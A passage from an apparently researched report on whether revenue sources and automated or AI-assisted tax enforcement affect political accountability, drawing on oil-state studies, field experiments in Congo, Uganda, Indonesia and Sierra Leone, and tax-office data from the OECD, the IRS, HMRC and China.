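Researchers still disagree about the statistical evidence. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss but varied considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, describes the evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer as robust.

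Smith and Waldner doubt that the curse is global. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democracies, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. In Africa and Southeast Asia, some have become democracies and others have stayed autocratic. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades, and the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl attributed this to its oil.

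Smith and Waldner think the small monarchies on the eastern shore of the Arabian Peninsula distort the evidence for a political resource curse through survivorship bias, because datasets include only countries that exist. Most small principalities around the world disappeared into larger neighbours, and oil may be part of the reason the Gulf's did not. If so, each Gulf monarchy adds an oil-rich autocracy to the data, but the principalities that had no oil and vanished are missing from it. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they find no evidence of a political resource curse, and in some regions oil may even have helped new democracies to last. This is a strong objection to a general law about oil. It is less decisive against rentier theory, because the Gulf monarchies come closest to governing without taxes and are therefore the theory's most important cases.

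For rich democracies, the most relevant disagreement is over whether oil weakens existing democracies or only helps dictators survive. Most of the evidence supports the second view. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (Morrison, 2009) argues that money from outside the tax system stabilises democracies as well as autocracies. But oil can also make an elected government harder to unseat. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states from the late 1920s onwards. According to Smith and Waldner, they found that states with more oil and coal had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor, with wider margins of victory and more votes for incumbents; as with electronic tolls, politicians had less to fear from voters.

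Clase describes a 2026 mathematical model by Nusrat Molla, Simon Levin and Elke Weber in which resource-rich regions either develop a varied economy with strong institutions or fall into a trap, dependent on extraction and with weak institutions. Regions that had well-educated people and strong communities before extraction began are much more likely to avoid the trap. A temporary shock, such as a fall in prices, can still push a healthy region into it, and recovery is hard even after the shock has passed. The model shows that such a trap could arise from forces that other researchers have measured separately, but does not show how often it does.

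### What carries over to AI enforcement

The tax explanation for weak accountability in oil states depends on people not paying tax. A Kuwaiti who has never had a tax bill has no reason to ask how their taxes are spent. When an AI system finds someone's undeclared income, that person gets a tax bill and probably resents it, so Ghana's shopkeepers in 1995 are a closer comparison.

The spending and repression mechanisms apply in part to AI tax enforcement, because a government that collects tax more cheaply has more money for police and for its supporters. But unlike an oil ruler, it has to take that money from other people, who may object.

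The history of oil states suggests that the revenue-source argument holds only when the government controls the revenue. Autocracies with oil were as likely as others to become democracies while foreign companies kept much of the profit. They became less likely than others only after their governments had taken control of the money.

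## Local studies since 2010: how people respond to taxes and to windfalls

Comparisons between countries cannot separate the effect of a tax from everything else happening when a government introduced it. Since about 2010, researchers have also studied single cities and small groups of people, often choosing at random who faces a tax.

When a state taxes people, it asks them for money. They hand it over, learn something about how much the government takes, and may have a chance to refuse. Any of these might lead them to demand more of their government. An AI tax office could still ask for the money, take it and state the sum, but refusing would be much harder. The collection argument is therefore strongest if people demand more because they can refuse. If the office took the money from bank accounts without sending a bill, it would also stop asking.

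### A first property tax in Kananga

When the Democratic Republic of Congo redrew its provinces in 2015, Kasaï Central lost a diamond-rich territory and, according to its finance minister, about 40 per cent of its revenue. The governor turned to a property tax that officials had never tried to collect from most residents of Kananga, the provincial capital of about a million people. The government was undemocratic, and the country cancelled its elections in 2016 and 2017.

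Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied the campaign with the provincial government's help. The government randomly chose 253 of the city's 431 neighbourhoods for the first round. Collectors there went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house, asked the owner to pay and printed a receipt for those who did. Nine owners in ten owed about $2 a year, roughly what a typical household earned in a day. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did. The analysis covers 356 neighbourhoods, because fighting in early 2017 kept interviewers out of one part of the city and a few neighbourhoods had no homes.

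The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. Most owners who met a collector still did not pay, and the government rarely punished them.

Weigel measured political engagement through two activities. Interviewers invited owners from both sets of neighbourhoods to one of five town hall meetings, which the finance minister chaired. They also handed out anonymous forms for rating the government, which owners had to take to a locked box in the city centre. Taking part cost people about a day's household income in fares and lost working time.

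| What owners did | Neighbourhoods without the campaign | Increase caused by the campaign, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a town hall meeting | 17% | 4.5 (2.0) |
| Handed in a form | 10% | 2.4 (1.2) |
| Did at least one of these | 16% | 5.0 (1.6) |
| Did both | 3.5% | 2.7 (0.9) |

The figures for meetings cover only owners whom interviewers reached before the government cancelled the remaining meetings because of violence, which is why "at least one" is lower than "attended" in the first column. Five points is an increase of nearly a third. Interviewers approached people an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect was no weaker where the gap was longer. Some owners in both sets of neighbourhoods had received leaflets about the tax, so hearing about it is unlikely to explain the difference. Anger about extortion is also unlikely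 to explain it, because Weigel (2020) found in *Supplementary Data and Appendix for The Participation Dividend Of Taxation* that few owners reported paying bribes and that the campaign did not change how many did.

### Owners who had not paid

In the taxed neighbourhoods, owners who paid the tax and owners who did not took part at similar rates. Non-payers made up 86 per cent of the owners who took part and nearly 90 per cent of all owners. A more useful comparison is between owners whom the collectors had registered and those they had missed, usually by accident. Registered owners were about four percentage points more likely to take part. Among registered owners, those who paid were 0.8 percentage points less likely to take part than those who did not.

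This last estimate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the true effect of paying could lie between about −8 and +6 points, a range that includes an effect as large as the whole campaign's. Owners also chose whether to pay, although Weigel argues that hidden differences between payers and non-payers would be more likely to create a false link than to hide a real one. Registration and the request for money probably brought people to the meetings, and payment probably added little.

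Weigel thinks most of them came to bargain. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly linked paying tax to better government. One speaker complained that erosion threatened the neighbourhood and the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?" If Weigel is right, automated enforcement would remove their reason for coming, because people have nothing to bargain with if the state can take their tax without their cooperation.

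Bargaining does not easily explain why owners who had already paid also came. Weigel thinks they had given up their leverage, but the tax falls due every year and they could still refuse the next one. Another explanation is that the campaign convinced people that the state had become capable enough to be worth influencing. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods thought the government knew more about taxpayers, collected more and lost less to theft. If this explanation is right, a very capable AI tax office might draw more people into politics. Two findings count against this explanation. People who lived close to a taxed neighbourhood, and so could have seen the collectors at work, were no more likely to take part, and neither were owners who had received several visits.

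In a commentary for ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, Weigel and Elie Kabue Ngindu point out that many residents were facing the tax for the first time. The experiment is therefore no basis for predicting how people react when a government enforces a familiar tax more strictly, which is mostly what AI helps tax offices in rich countries do. Three quarters of the people at the town halls were men, so even where the tax increased participation, it did so unequally.

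### A tax that nobody can refuse

Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, designed a game in which players could not refuse to pay tax. In Kampala, Uganda's capital, 296 people from poor neighbourhoods played as Citizens in 2012, each paired with an anonymous Leader. In one version, the Citizen earned 1,000 shillings, about 40 US cents, and paid half in tax. The organisers doubled the tax and gave the Leader the resulting 1,000 shillings. In the other version, the Citizen earned 500 shillings and the Leader received 1,000 as a grant. Either way, the Citizen ended up with 500 shillings and the Leader with 1,000, which the Leader could share or keep.

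The Citizen could then pay 100 shillings to make the Leader lose 400. Nobody received the lost money, and the Citizen would not meet that Leader again, so a Citizen who cared only about money would never punish. Citizens punished anyway, and they demanded more when the money had come from a tax. On average, untaxed Citizens punished Leaders who handed over less than 408 shillings. For taxed Citizens the threshold was about 460 shillings, or 13 per cent higher. The increase was about 30 per cent among the group with the most experience of paying taxes.

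Martin attributes this to *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining the same amount. A simplified version of the model shows why that would raise people's demands. Suppose that losses count double, and let *g* be what the Leader hands over, in hundreds of shillings. An untaxed Citizen sees all of it as a gain, so the shortfall from a Leader who gives everything feels like:

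10 − *g*

A taxed Citizen who has lost 5 needs the first 5 just to get back to where they started. If the Leader hands over less than that, the shortfall feels like:

5 + 2 × (5 − *g*) = 15 − 2*g*

The average untaxed Citizen punished when *g* fell below 4.08, a felt shortfall of 5.92. A taxed Citizen feels the same shortfall when 15 − 2*g* = 5.92, or *g* = 4.54. The model therefore predicts a threshold of 454 shillings, close to the 460 that Martin observed. Because the model assumes that losses count double, the match shows only that ordinary loss aversion could produce an effect of this size.

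The game is the clearest evidence against the idea that people demand more only when they can withhold their taxes. But it gave every Citizen a cheap punishment that always worked. Kananga's residents had no such punishment, and neither do people in most autocracies. The result supports the view that a compulsory tax makes people want to hold leaders to account, but whether they can do so depends on elections, courts or protest.

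Until 2006, adult men in Uganda owed a "graduated tax", and the government could jail those who did not pay. According to Martin, the government abolished the tax only after the opposition had rallied people against it. Local observers think people then took less interest in what the government did, although the tax had never involved any bargaining. In 2012, almost $20 million of foreign aid disappeared from accounts in the prime minister's office, and Ugandans barely protested. The same year, market vendors in the town of Lira, who paid fees to the council, dumped rubbish outside City Hall because the council had stopped collecting their waste. Collection soon resumed. Martin chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment.

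### Whose money it is

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, simulated a compulsory tax in Blora, an Indonesian district that gets most of its revenue from the central government and also receives oil and gas money. Visitors went to the homes of 1,863 people and paid them for their time. One group received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40), had to hand back 4,000 as the tax, and was then told that taxes supplied a large part of the district's budget. The other group received 10,000 rupiah, paid no tax, and was told that most of the budget came from outside the district.

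Afterwards, 81 per cent of the taxed group wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76 per cent of the others. Everyone also received a postcard to drop in a local mailbox, on which they could say whether they were satisfied with the district government or wanted it to do better. The organisers had promised to share the results with candidates in the coming election. Just under 80 per cent of people returned the card, whether or not they had been taxed. The tax affected people's answers only if the visitors had given them no figures on public spending. In that group, the share asking for better government exceeded the share who were satisfied by 77 percentage points with the tax and 71 points without it.

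People who received spending figures had guessed that about 55 per cent of the budget went on services and programmes for residents, but learned that it was about 30 per cent. Taxpayers and people who had paid no tax were equally disappointed and equally willing to complain. So knowing how a government spends its money can have some of the same effects as paying taxes. An autocrat who collects taxes automatically could still keep that information secret.

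Paler's survey also tested why the tax had an effect. The payment itself seems not to have mattered much, since people who had just lost 4,000 rupiah were no keener than the others to gamble on winning that amount. People in the taxed group did not feel that they had more power over the government either. But they thought that taxes supplied 38 per cent of the budget, compared with 10 per cent in the other group, and they were slightly more likely to say that the money belonged to citizens. These results do not fit well with Martin's emphasis on loss, though people may not think of a small sum that a visitor has just handed them as their own money.

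A team re-ran the data and code from Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's online atlas of repeated studies. This rules out most errors in the calculations, but the team did not repeat the experiment on new people.

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue that people expect more of a government when they feel that public money is theirs. They report supporting evidence from experiments in Ghana and Uganda, including a nationally representative one in Uganda. On this view, taxes matter because they create that feeling of ownership, and oil money could have the same effect if people came to see it as their own. Alvarado et al. (2024) tried to create a feeling of ownership over both local taxes and mining fees in Peruvian districts that receive the fees. They found this easier to do for taxes, but people who were barely aware of paying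 tax felt less ownership of tax revenue.

Taxpayers' sense of ownership could survive strict enforcement, because people can feel it even when they cannot refuse to pay. But they have to know that they are paying, as the evidence on electronic tolls and withholding suggests.

### A say before the bill in Freetown

Levi's theory of quasi-voluntary compliance also predicts the reverse effect, that people will pay more willingly once the government has listened to them. Researchers had a chance to test this in Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, while its mayor was rebuilding the property tax. The city computerized the whole system, registered properties it had missed and raised its total billing fivefold, with most of the increase falling on valuable homes. Revenue tripled in the first year.

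IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* describes an experiment in which researchers and the city council invited 1,809 property owners to join WhatsApp groups called "digital town halls". Owners discussed local problems with neighbours and politicians, then voted on a project worth about $1,500 for their area. A comparison group received the same services without taking part, so any difference between the groups came from having a say.

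Owners who took part trusted the government more and felt that it listened to them more, whichever party they supported. On average, they were no more likely to pay their tax. The share who paid rose by 7.4 percentage points, or about a third, among supporters of the mayor's party, but fell by 4 points among opponents. The researchers think that the discussions taught people where the parties stood on the tax, and that people then followed their own party.

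Contrary to the bargaining account, consultation brought in no extra money overall. If that is common, governments already have less financial reason to listen to citizens than the theory assumes, and AI enforcement would remove a smaller incentive. However, the stakes were small, and the experiment took place while political parties were fighting over the tax itself. The 7.4-point rise among supporters was an increase of a third, which implies that fewer than one in four of them had been paying before. Even with a fully digital register, most owners could still refuse to pay.

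### What local governments did with the money

Except for the rubbish collection in Lira, these findings are about what citizens did or wanted. Weigel did not measure whether Kananga's government improved its services, because decisions about services cover areas larger than a neighbourhood and take several years.

Studies of towns in Latin America come closer to measuring how governments behave. Weigel cites Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) and Lucie Gadenne (2017) on Brazil, and Luis Martínez (2019) on Colombia, as evidence that local governments are less corrupt and spend more on public services when taxes supply a larger share of their revenue. Brollo and colleagues argue that a mayor who receives a larger grant can steal more and still satisfy voters who don't know how much money came in, which attracts dishonest candidates. Taxes give residents a better idea of the size of the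 budget. Neither effect depends on people being able to refuse to pay, so a mayor whose software collects every tax bill would face equally well-informed voters, as long as they saw the bills.

The difference in services may arise because mining revenue rises and falls with world prices. A mayor who cannot count on the money next year has good reason not to hire teachers with it. That would make windfalls look worse than taxes even if mayors were equally accountable for both, though it would not explain the corruption.

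Local windfalls also differ from national ones in their effect on taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares Indonesian districts that received resource money after a 1999 reform with neighbouring districts that did not. The districts with the extra money spent more but did not cut local taxes, so the rentier state's tax mechanism could not have operated there.

The experiments are also limited as a guide to AI tax enforcement. They involved a $2 tax bill or a few coins, took place where the state was weak, and followed people for about a year at most. No one has randomly assigned efficient automated tax offices to cities and tracked their governments over a decade.

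Governments may also choose their taxes with the public's reaction in mind. In Kananga, everyone the collectors asked became more likely to take part in politics, including the great majority who paid nothing, so the government faced a lot of new pressure for little money. Weigel suggests that this is one reason undemocratic governments in poor countries rely so little on property and income taxes and prefer taxes that people pay through higher prices. Until now, avoiding that reaction has often meant giving up revenue from property and income. With a system that took these taxes straight from people's accounts, a government could collect that revenue without sending collectors door to door.

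## Data and AI in tax offices today

Kananga's collectors had to go from door to door, and most property owners still did not pay. Tax offices in richer countries now use computers for much of the work of finding taxpayers and asking them to pay. Their systems have made it far easier to see income that leaves an electronic trace, and somewhat easier to choose whom to audit. They have helped much less with collecting from people who dispute or ignore a bill.

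### How many offices use AI

Tax officials apply the word "AI" to several kinds of software. *Rule-based matching* uses a rule written by an official to compare a figure on a tax return with the same figure from a bank or employer and flag any difference. *Machine learning* derives its own rule from the results of past audits and uses it to estimate how likely a new return is to be wrong. *Language-model agents*, the newest kind, read letters and documents and carry out several steps of a task without a separate instruction for each.

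The fullest adoption figures come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Compliance management* (2025), a chapter of the OECD's regular comparison of tax offices, covers 58 of them.

| Technology in use | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis tools | 72% | 97% |
| AI, including machine learning | 30% | 69% |
| Robotic process automation (software that follows fixed steps, such as copying figures between systems) | 23% | 60% |

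Rule-based checks are nearly as widespread as data analysis tools. In 2023, 91 per cent of the offices ran automatic checks on tax returns. AI is much newer. In 2016, 9 per cent of the offices used it, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025).

Other published figures for AI use range from under half to over 90 per cent because they count different things. The OECD also gives a figure of more than 90 per cent for 2023, which includes offices that were still installing their systems. The IGC's *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (2026) reports 48.5 per cent, but for an inventory that includes many poorer countries, and it counts ordinary data analysis as AI. The offices reported all this about themselves, and the OECD did not check the inventory's answers, according to its *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* (2025).

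Adoption figures also show little about how much work the software does. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), a set of slides by an OECD adviser, breaks AI use down by task. Its percentages match whole numbers of offices out of 39, which is apparently how many of the 54 offices in the inventory used AI. On that reading, 29 offices, only about half of the OECD forum's members, used AI to detect evasion and fraud in 2024, while 25 used it to assess risk, 23 to run virtual assistants and 17 to help officials make decisions. The slides list generative AI, which includes language models, as an emerging direction and give no share for it.

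### Finding the taxpayer and the income

A builder who works alone might take some payments by bank transfer and others in cash, and have a swimming pool that he never told the tax office about.

The OECD's *Tax administration* describes Greece using AI to find undeclared pools in satellite images. France compares aerial photographs with what owners have declared, and an official reviews each mismatch. Neither country's tax office needs the owner, a neighbour or a local headman to report what is on the property. For buildings and land, the software has replaced a kind of cooperation that tax collectors relied on for thousands of years.

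Thailand's tax office uses language software to sort electronic invoices into personal and business purchases, which exposes people who buy like a business but never registered as one. For example, a builder who orders forty bags of cement a week would stand out, but only if the supplier issued an invoice.

According to *Compliance management*, 47 per cent of the tax offices it covers require some taxpayers to use electronic invoices that go to the tax office, and 53 per cent receive data from devices such as cash registers. Banks, payment companies, other government departments and foreign tax offices supply much of the rest of the data. A builder's honesty therefore matters less than it did, but the tax office now relies on the builder's bank and cement merchant to keep accurate records and hand them over.

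Tax enforcement also relies on businesses' accounting software. Ingham (2026) reports in *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* that Britain's tax office, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), expects to gain the power in 2027 to inspect the programs and automated processes behind a company's tax figures. HMRC would have little need for this power if it could work out those figures itself.

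Cash remains the large gap in tax offices' data. If the builder offers a customer a lower price for cash and no invoice, both gain, so neither has a reason to report it. Nobody else knows, whereas in a large firm any employee might reveal the fraud. Software can detect that the builder bought enough tiles for thirty bathrooms and declared work on only twelve, but it cannot show who paid for the other eighteen, or how much.

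### Working out the debt

Matching already settles most of the tax calculation for wages and bank interest, without advanced AI. Tax offices have started to do the same for businesses. Close to 40 per cent of offices can prefill at least part of a VAT return, and about a quarter can do so for a company's income tax return, according to a summary of the OECD inventory. The taxpayer then checks the prefilled figures instead of reporting them.

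The builder's eighteen missing bathrooms are different because the tax office has only an estimate, while he knows what happened. He can say that he wasted the tiles, stored them or gave them to his brother. The office then needs either his records or a law that lets it tax him on the estimate unless he disproves it. Such a law would reduce the need for his cooperation more than a better estimate would.

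Property tax has the same problem, since nobody knows what a house is worth until someone sells it. *Discretion versus Algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2023) compared property valuations in Dakar, Senegal, based on officials' own judgement with valuations calculated by a formula from each building's recorded features. Officials using their own judgement tended to undervalue expensive properties most, so the formula placed more of the tax on the owners of those properties.

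The formula in Dakar was much simpler than machine learning, and it seems to have worked better because it took a decision away from officials who might be timid, friendly or corrupt. This matters for Boucoyannis's argument that representation grew where rulers could tax the powerful. If software makes it harder for rich owners to arrange a low valuation with an official, they have more reason to complain openly about the tax. They can also still dispute the value, and can afford good lawyers to do so.

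### Choosing whom to audit

The best-measured benefit of machine learning in tax offices is in choosing which returns to audit. An office can audit only a small share of them, so it gains if it can predict which ones are wrong.

A tax office learns the truth only about people it has audited, and officials chose those people because they looked suspicious, so a model trained on their cases may learn little about everyone else. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022) developed a method to deal with this and applied it to Italian tax returns and audits of people who run a business alone. They estimated what would have happened if the tax office had replaced the least productive tenth of its audits with the same number of audits of other taxpayers chosen by the algorithm. Detected evasion would have risen by as much as 38 per cent, and the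 money taxpayers actually paid back by 29 per cent.

These figures were calculated from past records, and the real gain could be smaller once evaders learned what the algorithm looks for. The gap between 38 and 29 per cent reflects additional evasion by people who would not or could not pay, which better selection cannot fix.

International figures do not yet show this kind of improvement. *Compliance management* reports that, on average across 40 countries, 57 per cent of audits changed the tax due in 2018 and 60 per cent did in 2023, while the share of tax offices using AI more than doubled. Audits may have found larger sums without moving this rate much, because it counts only whether the bill changed. But the extra tax from audits fell from 4 per cent of all collections to 3 per cent. The OECD suggests that taxpayers may have become more careful because they know how much data tax offices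 hold.

Extra tax from audits is about 3 per cent of collections, and would rise to about 4 per cent if every office raised its audit yield by the full 38 per cent. The indirect effect could be larger, because people who expect an audit declare more, as happened with the Danish letters. Even so, most tax is withheld by employers or paid by people and companies without an audit.

In the United States, tax officials use AI for advice and make the decisions themselves. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, puts the number in the hundreds by September 2026 and reports that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. Of the 126 uses listed in 2025, 43 concerned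 compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most of these models give a return a risk score or recommend an audit, and then an official chooses whether to go ahead.

The tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes describes a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, which found that the IRS's audit selection models had led to a high percentage of audits that changed nothing. The inspector general recommended feeding the results of finished audits back into the models, a basic step in machine learning.

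### Writing to the taxpayer and reading the reply

Once an office has picked the builder's return, it has to get an answer from him. Offices still need taxpayers to cooperate at this stage, and much of the AI they use here helps to persuade them. Japan's tax office predicts whether a phone call, a letter or a visit will work best for each person who owes money, and which days and times that person is likely to answer the phone. The share of calls answered rose by 8.6 percentage points. Brazil adjusts the tone of its letters to the type of taxpayer.

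Tax offices are beginning to use language models to process taxpayers' replies. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports on a pilot that IRS official Jim Clifford described in November. Existing machine-learning models flag unusual returns and compare them with other data. The AI agent would then organise the letters between the IRS and the taxpayer, and read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends. It would "build a case" and pass it to an employee to decide. Clifford gave no date for wider use.

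In *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (Contestability, 2026), a note on the pilot, the researcher Kerry Thornhill imagines a woman who answers an identity check with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent summarizes them as "address documents provided", and the employee keeps the hold on her return without seeing the letter. An official makes the decision, as the IRS promises, but relies on the agent's summary of the evidence. Public descriptions of the pilot do not make clear whether employees will see the original documents.

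Britain is buying similar tools in a deal worth up to £2 billion that includes AI for caseworkers and software for analysing fraud (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*). Singapore's tax office uses language models to answer taxpayers' questions. The IRS's voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier. In June, the US inspector general said the IRS should develop a way to measure the accuracy of its automated chats about tax debts (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

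AI systems in tax offices change how much a government needs its own officials. Chinese emperors could not watch all their tax officials, but the IRS already uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees on its computer systems, which protects taxpayers' private records and makes staff easier to supervise. If AI agents also prepare the cases, fewer people will take part in each decision, and fewer could refuse an order to tax the government's opponents unfairly. For now, employees still make the final decision.

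### Getting the money

If the builder ignores every letter, HMRC can take the debt directly from his bank account, so his cooperation matters much less if his money is in a UK bank than if it is in cash or abroad. Harris-Davison and Grice (2026), in *HMRC bank account raid powers spark concern over burden of proof*, report doubts about how HMRC calculates these debts, because an error now leads straight to a loss of money. The power comes from a law that banks must obey and would work without AI, but AI can produce many more debts for HMRC to collect.

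Finding money that people owe is easier than recovering it. In October, American officials announced that an enforcement campaign had uncovered $490 million in suspected tax fraud, but it was unclear how much they would recover (Heckman, 2026, *Enforcement ‘surge’ from DOJ, IRS uncovers $490M in suspected tax fraud*). HMRC credits AI and data analysis with £10 billion in one year (Collosa, 2026, *La Hacienda británica recupera y evita perder 10.000 millones con IA*). That figure, a little over 1 per cent of what HMRC collects, combines money it recovered with its estimate of what it would otherwise have lost, which nobody can check directly.

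The best experiments on tax collection come from Africa, where tax offices face more basic problems, such as locating properties. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with a municipal government in Ghana, in which randomly chosen property tax collectors received tablets that helped them find properties on a map. They delivered 27 per cent more bills than the other collectors and collected 103 per cent more money.

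Extra bills cannot explain most of that difference. If revenue had risen only in line with bills, it would have gone up by 27 per cent, so revenue per bill must have risen by about 60 per cent (2.03 ÷ 1.27 = 1.6). Dzansi and colleagues found that collectors with tablets learned faster which households were willing and able to pay, and focused on them. The technology doubled revenue by helping collectors find the people most ready to cooperate, so Ghana's gain is little evidence that better tools replace cooperation.

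Okunogbe (2021), in *Becoming Legible to the State*, studied how property owners respond when a government shows that it has identified them. Liberia's tax authority sent owners notices, some of which named the owner and included a photograph of the building. Notices with these details more than quadrupled the share of owners who paid, from a very low base, but only if they also explained the penalties for not paying.

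The standard evasion formula accounts for that result. It multiplies the chance of detection, *p*, by the charge that follows, *f*. A name and a photograph make detection almost certain, but if owners expect no charge, the product is still close to zero. Satellite images and record-matching also raise *p*, while *f* depends on bailiffs, banks and courts, and on a government willing to use them against voters.

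### Hearing the appeal

The builder may argue that the estimate is wrong, and sometimes he will be right. A matching system can confuse two people with the same name or count a loan from a relative as income. At the same error rate, an office that checks every return makes a hundred times as many such mistakes as one that checks one return in a hundred by hand.

Appeals limit how quickly a tax office can expand enforcement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office sends 20,000 disputed-income bills a year, that 5 per cent of people appeal, and that the tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a year, just enough to keep up. If AI raises the number of bills to 30,000, appeals rise to 1,500 and the backlog grows by 500 a year. After four years, 2,000 people are waiting, and a new appeal takes two years to reach a hearing. People with weak cases then have a reason to appeal just to postpone payment,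 unless the law makes everyone pay first, which hurts people with strong cases.

AI could speed up the hearings too. Brazil uses machine learning to group similar tax appeals and suggest text to the officials who handle them. But taxpayers can use language models to write appeals that once needed an accountant, which would tend to slow the hearings down.

### Limits that better software does not remove

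As AI improves, tax offices may have less trouble reading messy documents and tracing money through chains of companies. Italy already has a tool that draws the links between companies as a graph so that auditors can spot suspicious chains of VAT transactions. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says* (2026), some offices have used AI to cut the time they spend tracking unpaid VAT from nine months to three.

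Income that companies shift abroad is harder to police. A multinational's branch in a low-tax country can charge its other branches a high price for using a brand name, which moves profit there legally if the price is fair. The tax office may see every payment and still have to argue about what the brand is worth. Governments have agreed to exchange bank data across borders, but each depends on the others to collect it properly.

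Large companies also have influence because so much money passes through them. *Compliance management* reports that the special offices for the largest taxpayers handle, on average, 2.7 per cent of companies and 44 per cent of all net revenue, including the tax those companies withhold from their workers. AI may make a government less dependent on the honesty of builders without reducing its dependence on a few thousand corporate payroll departments.

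Politicians do not always want strong enforcement either. In August 2022, Congress gave the IRS about $79.4 billion to spend over nine years. Later laws took back or blocked about two thirds of it, leaving $25.9 billion. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and that its headcount has barely changed since, even with more than 4,000 new hires. The team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost over three quarters of its staff in the cuts.

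IRS officials told the GAO that they may never use one of their models, which ranks returns for audit, because there may be nobody to carry out the audits. They also warned that fewer audits will produce fewer results for training new models, so the software could get worse. AI may mostly help tax offices that are losing staff to keep up, and 60 per cent of the offices in the OECD's comparison report that their staff is shrinking.

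A government can reverse this kind of weakness quickly because the invoices, bank records and matching systems stay in place when auditors leave. A later government that wanted to collect more aggressively would mainly need to hire people or let the AI agents decide.

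## Politics where enforcement was automated

Several governments have automated much of their tax enforcement, but their politics since then are hard to interpret. Most of these systems match invoices and records, and few use much AI. Writers tend to pick cases where something dramatic happened, and all these countries were changing in other ways at the same time. Of the cases below, only Italy's has a study that tries to isolate the effect of enforcement.

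### China

When China introduced VAT nationwide in 1994, businesses could easily cheat. A business owes VAT on its sales but can deduct the VAT it paid on its supplies, so each supplier's invoice lowers its tax bill. Suppliers wrote their invoices by hand, so a business could alter the amount on one or invent one, and an official who suspected this had to look for the matching copy in the supplier's records.

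The government began the Golden Tax Project that year to stop the fraud. It abandoned the first attempt, a pilot in 50 cities, by the end of 1996. Clerks had mistyped invoices, and firms could still invent purchases from places outside the pilot. The second phase, which began in 2001, worked much better. *Technological Adoption and Taxation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how sellers had to switch to computer-generated invoices. Each invoice had an encrypted code that was also sent to a national database, so an invented invoice had no match there. During 2001 the share of invoices that officials identified as fraudulent fell from 0.22 to 0.02 per cent.

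The reform covered the whole country, so Fan and colleagues compared industries. Firms that spent heavily on wages and rent, which were not deductible, had more reason to report fake purchases than firms that mostly bought materials. After 2001, VAT payments rose most in the industries with few deductible costs, where firms claimed smaller deductions while their reported sales barely changed. They estimate that computerised invoices produced 13.7 per cent of the growth in VAT between 1998 and 2007. An earlier version, *Computerizing VAT Invoices in China*, found a larger effect, 27.1 per cent of VAT revenue over five years, so the size of the gain is less certain than the fact that there was one.

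A third phase extended the project to every tax from 2013, and a fourth began in 2022. Online platforms now also report on the people who sell or work through them. In the first quarter of 2026, 9,692 platforms did so, 39 per cent more than in the first round in October 2025, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *內地上半年查處涉稅違法行為挽回1806億人民幣*.

Tax enforcement of all kinds in China recovered 180.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier (Liu, 2026, *上半年全国查处涉税违法行为挽回税款1806亿元*). This was less than 2 per cent of the tax collected in those months. The increase, about 31 billion yuan, could explain at most 7 per cent of the growth in tax revenue. The head of the tax administration attributed that growth to the economy and recovering factory prices (China Daily, 2026, *China's tax revenue tops 10t yuan in H1 as economy improves*).

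China was already authoritarian when the Golden Tax Project began. The Communist Party had governed without competitive elections for 45 years, so there was little accountability to lose. China is therefore better evidence of how rulers use a strong tax office when voters cannot remove them than of whether automated enforcement weakens accountability.

Changdong Zhang, a political scientist at Peking University, argues in *Governing and Ruling* (2021) that such rulers face a "representation dilemma", because taxpayers demand more political power as the state gets better at taxing them. Jiang (2023), in a review of the book, explains that the party eases the problem by running a "half-tax state", which relies on state-owned companies, non-tax revenue and taxes that people pay through prices. In a national survey of city residents, Zhang found that they had little awareness of the tax they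 pay.

Lü and Zhang (2026), in *Taxation and Governance in Contemporary China*, contend that this low awareness is deliberate. Businesses pay more than 90 per cent of China's taxes. Most of the Golden Tax money also went towards collecting tax from businesses, and the tax office still relies largely on rich individuals to report their own income. Estimates of personal income tax evasion range from 30 to 80 per cent, mostly on non-salary income.

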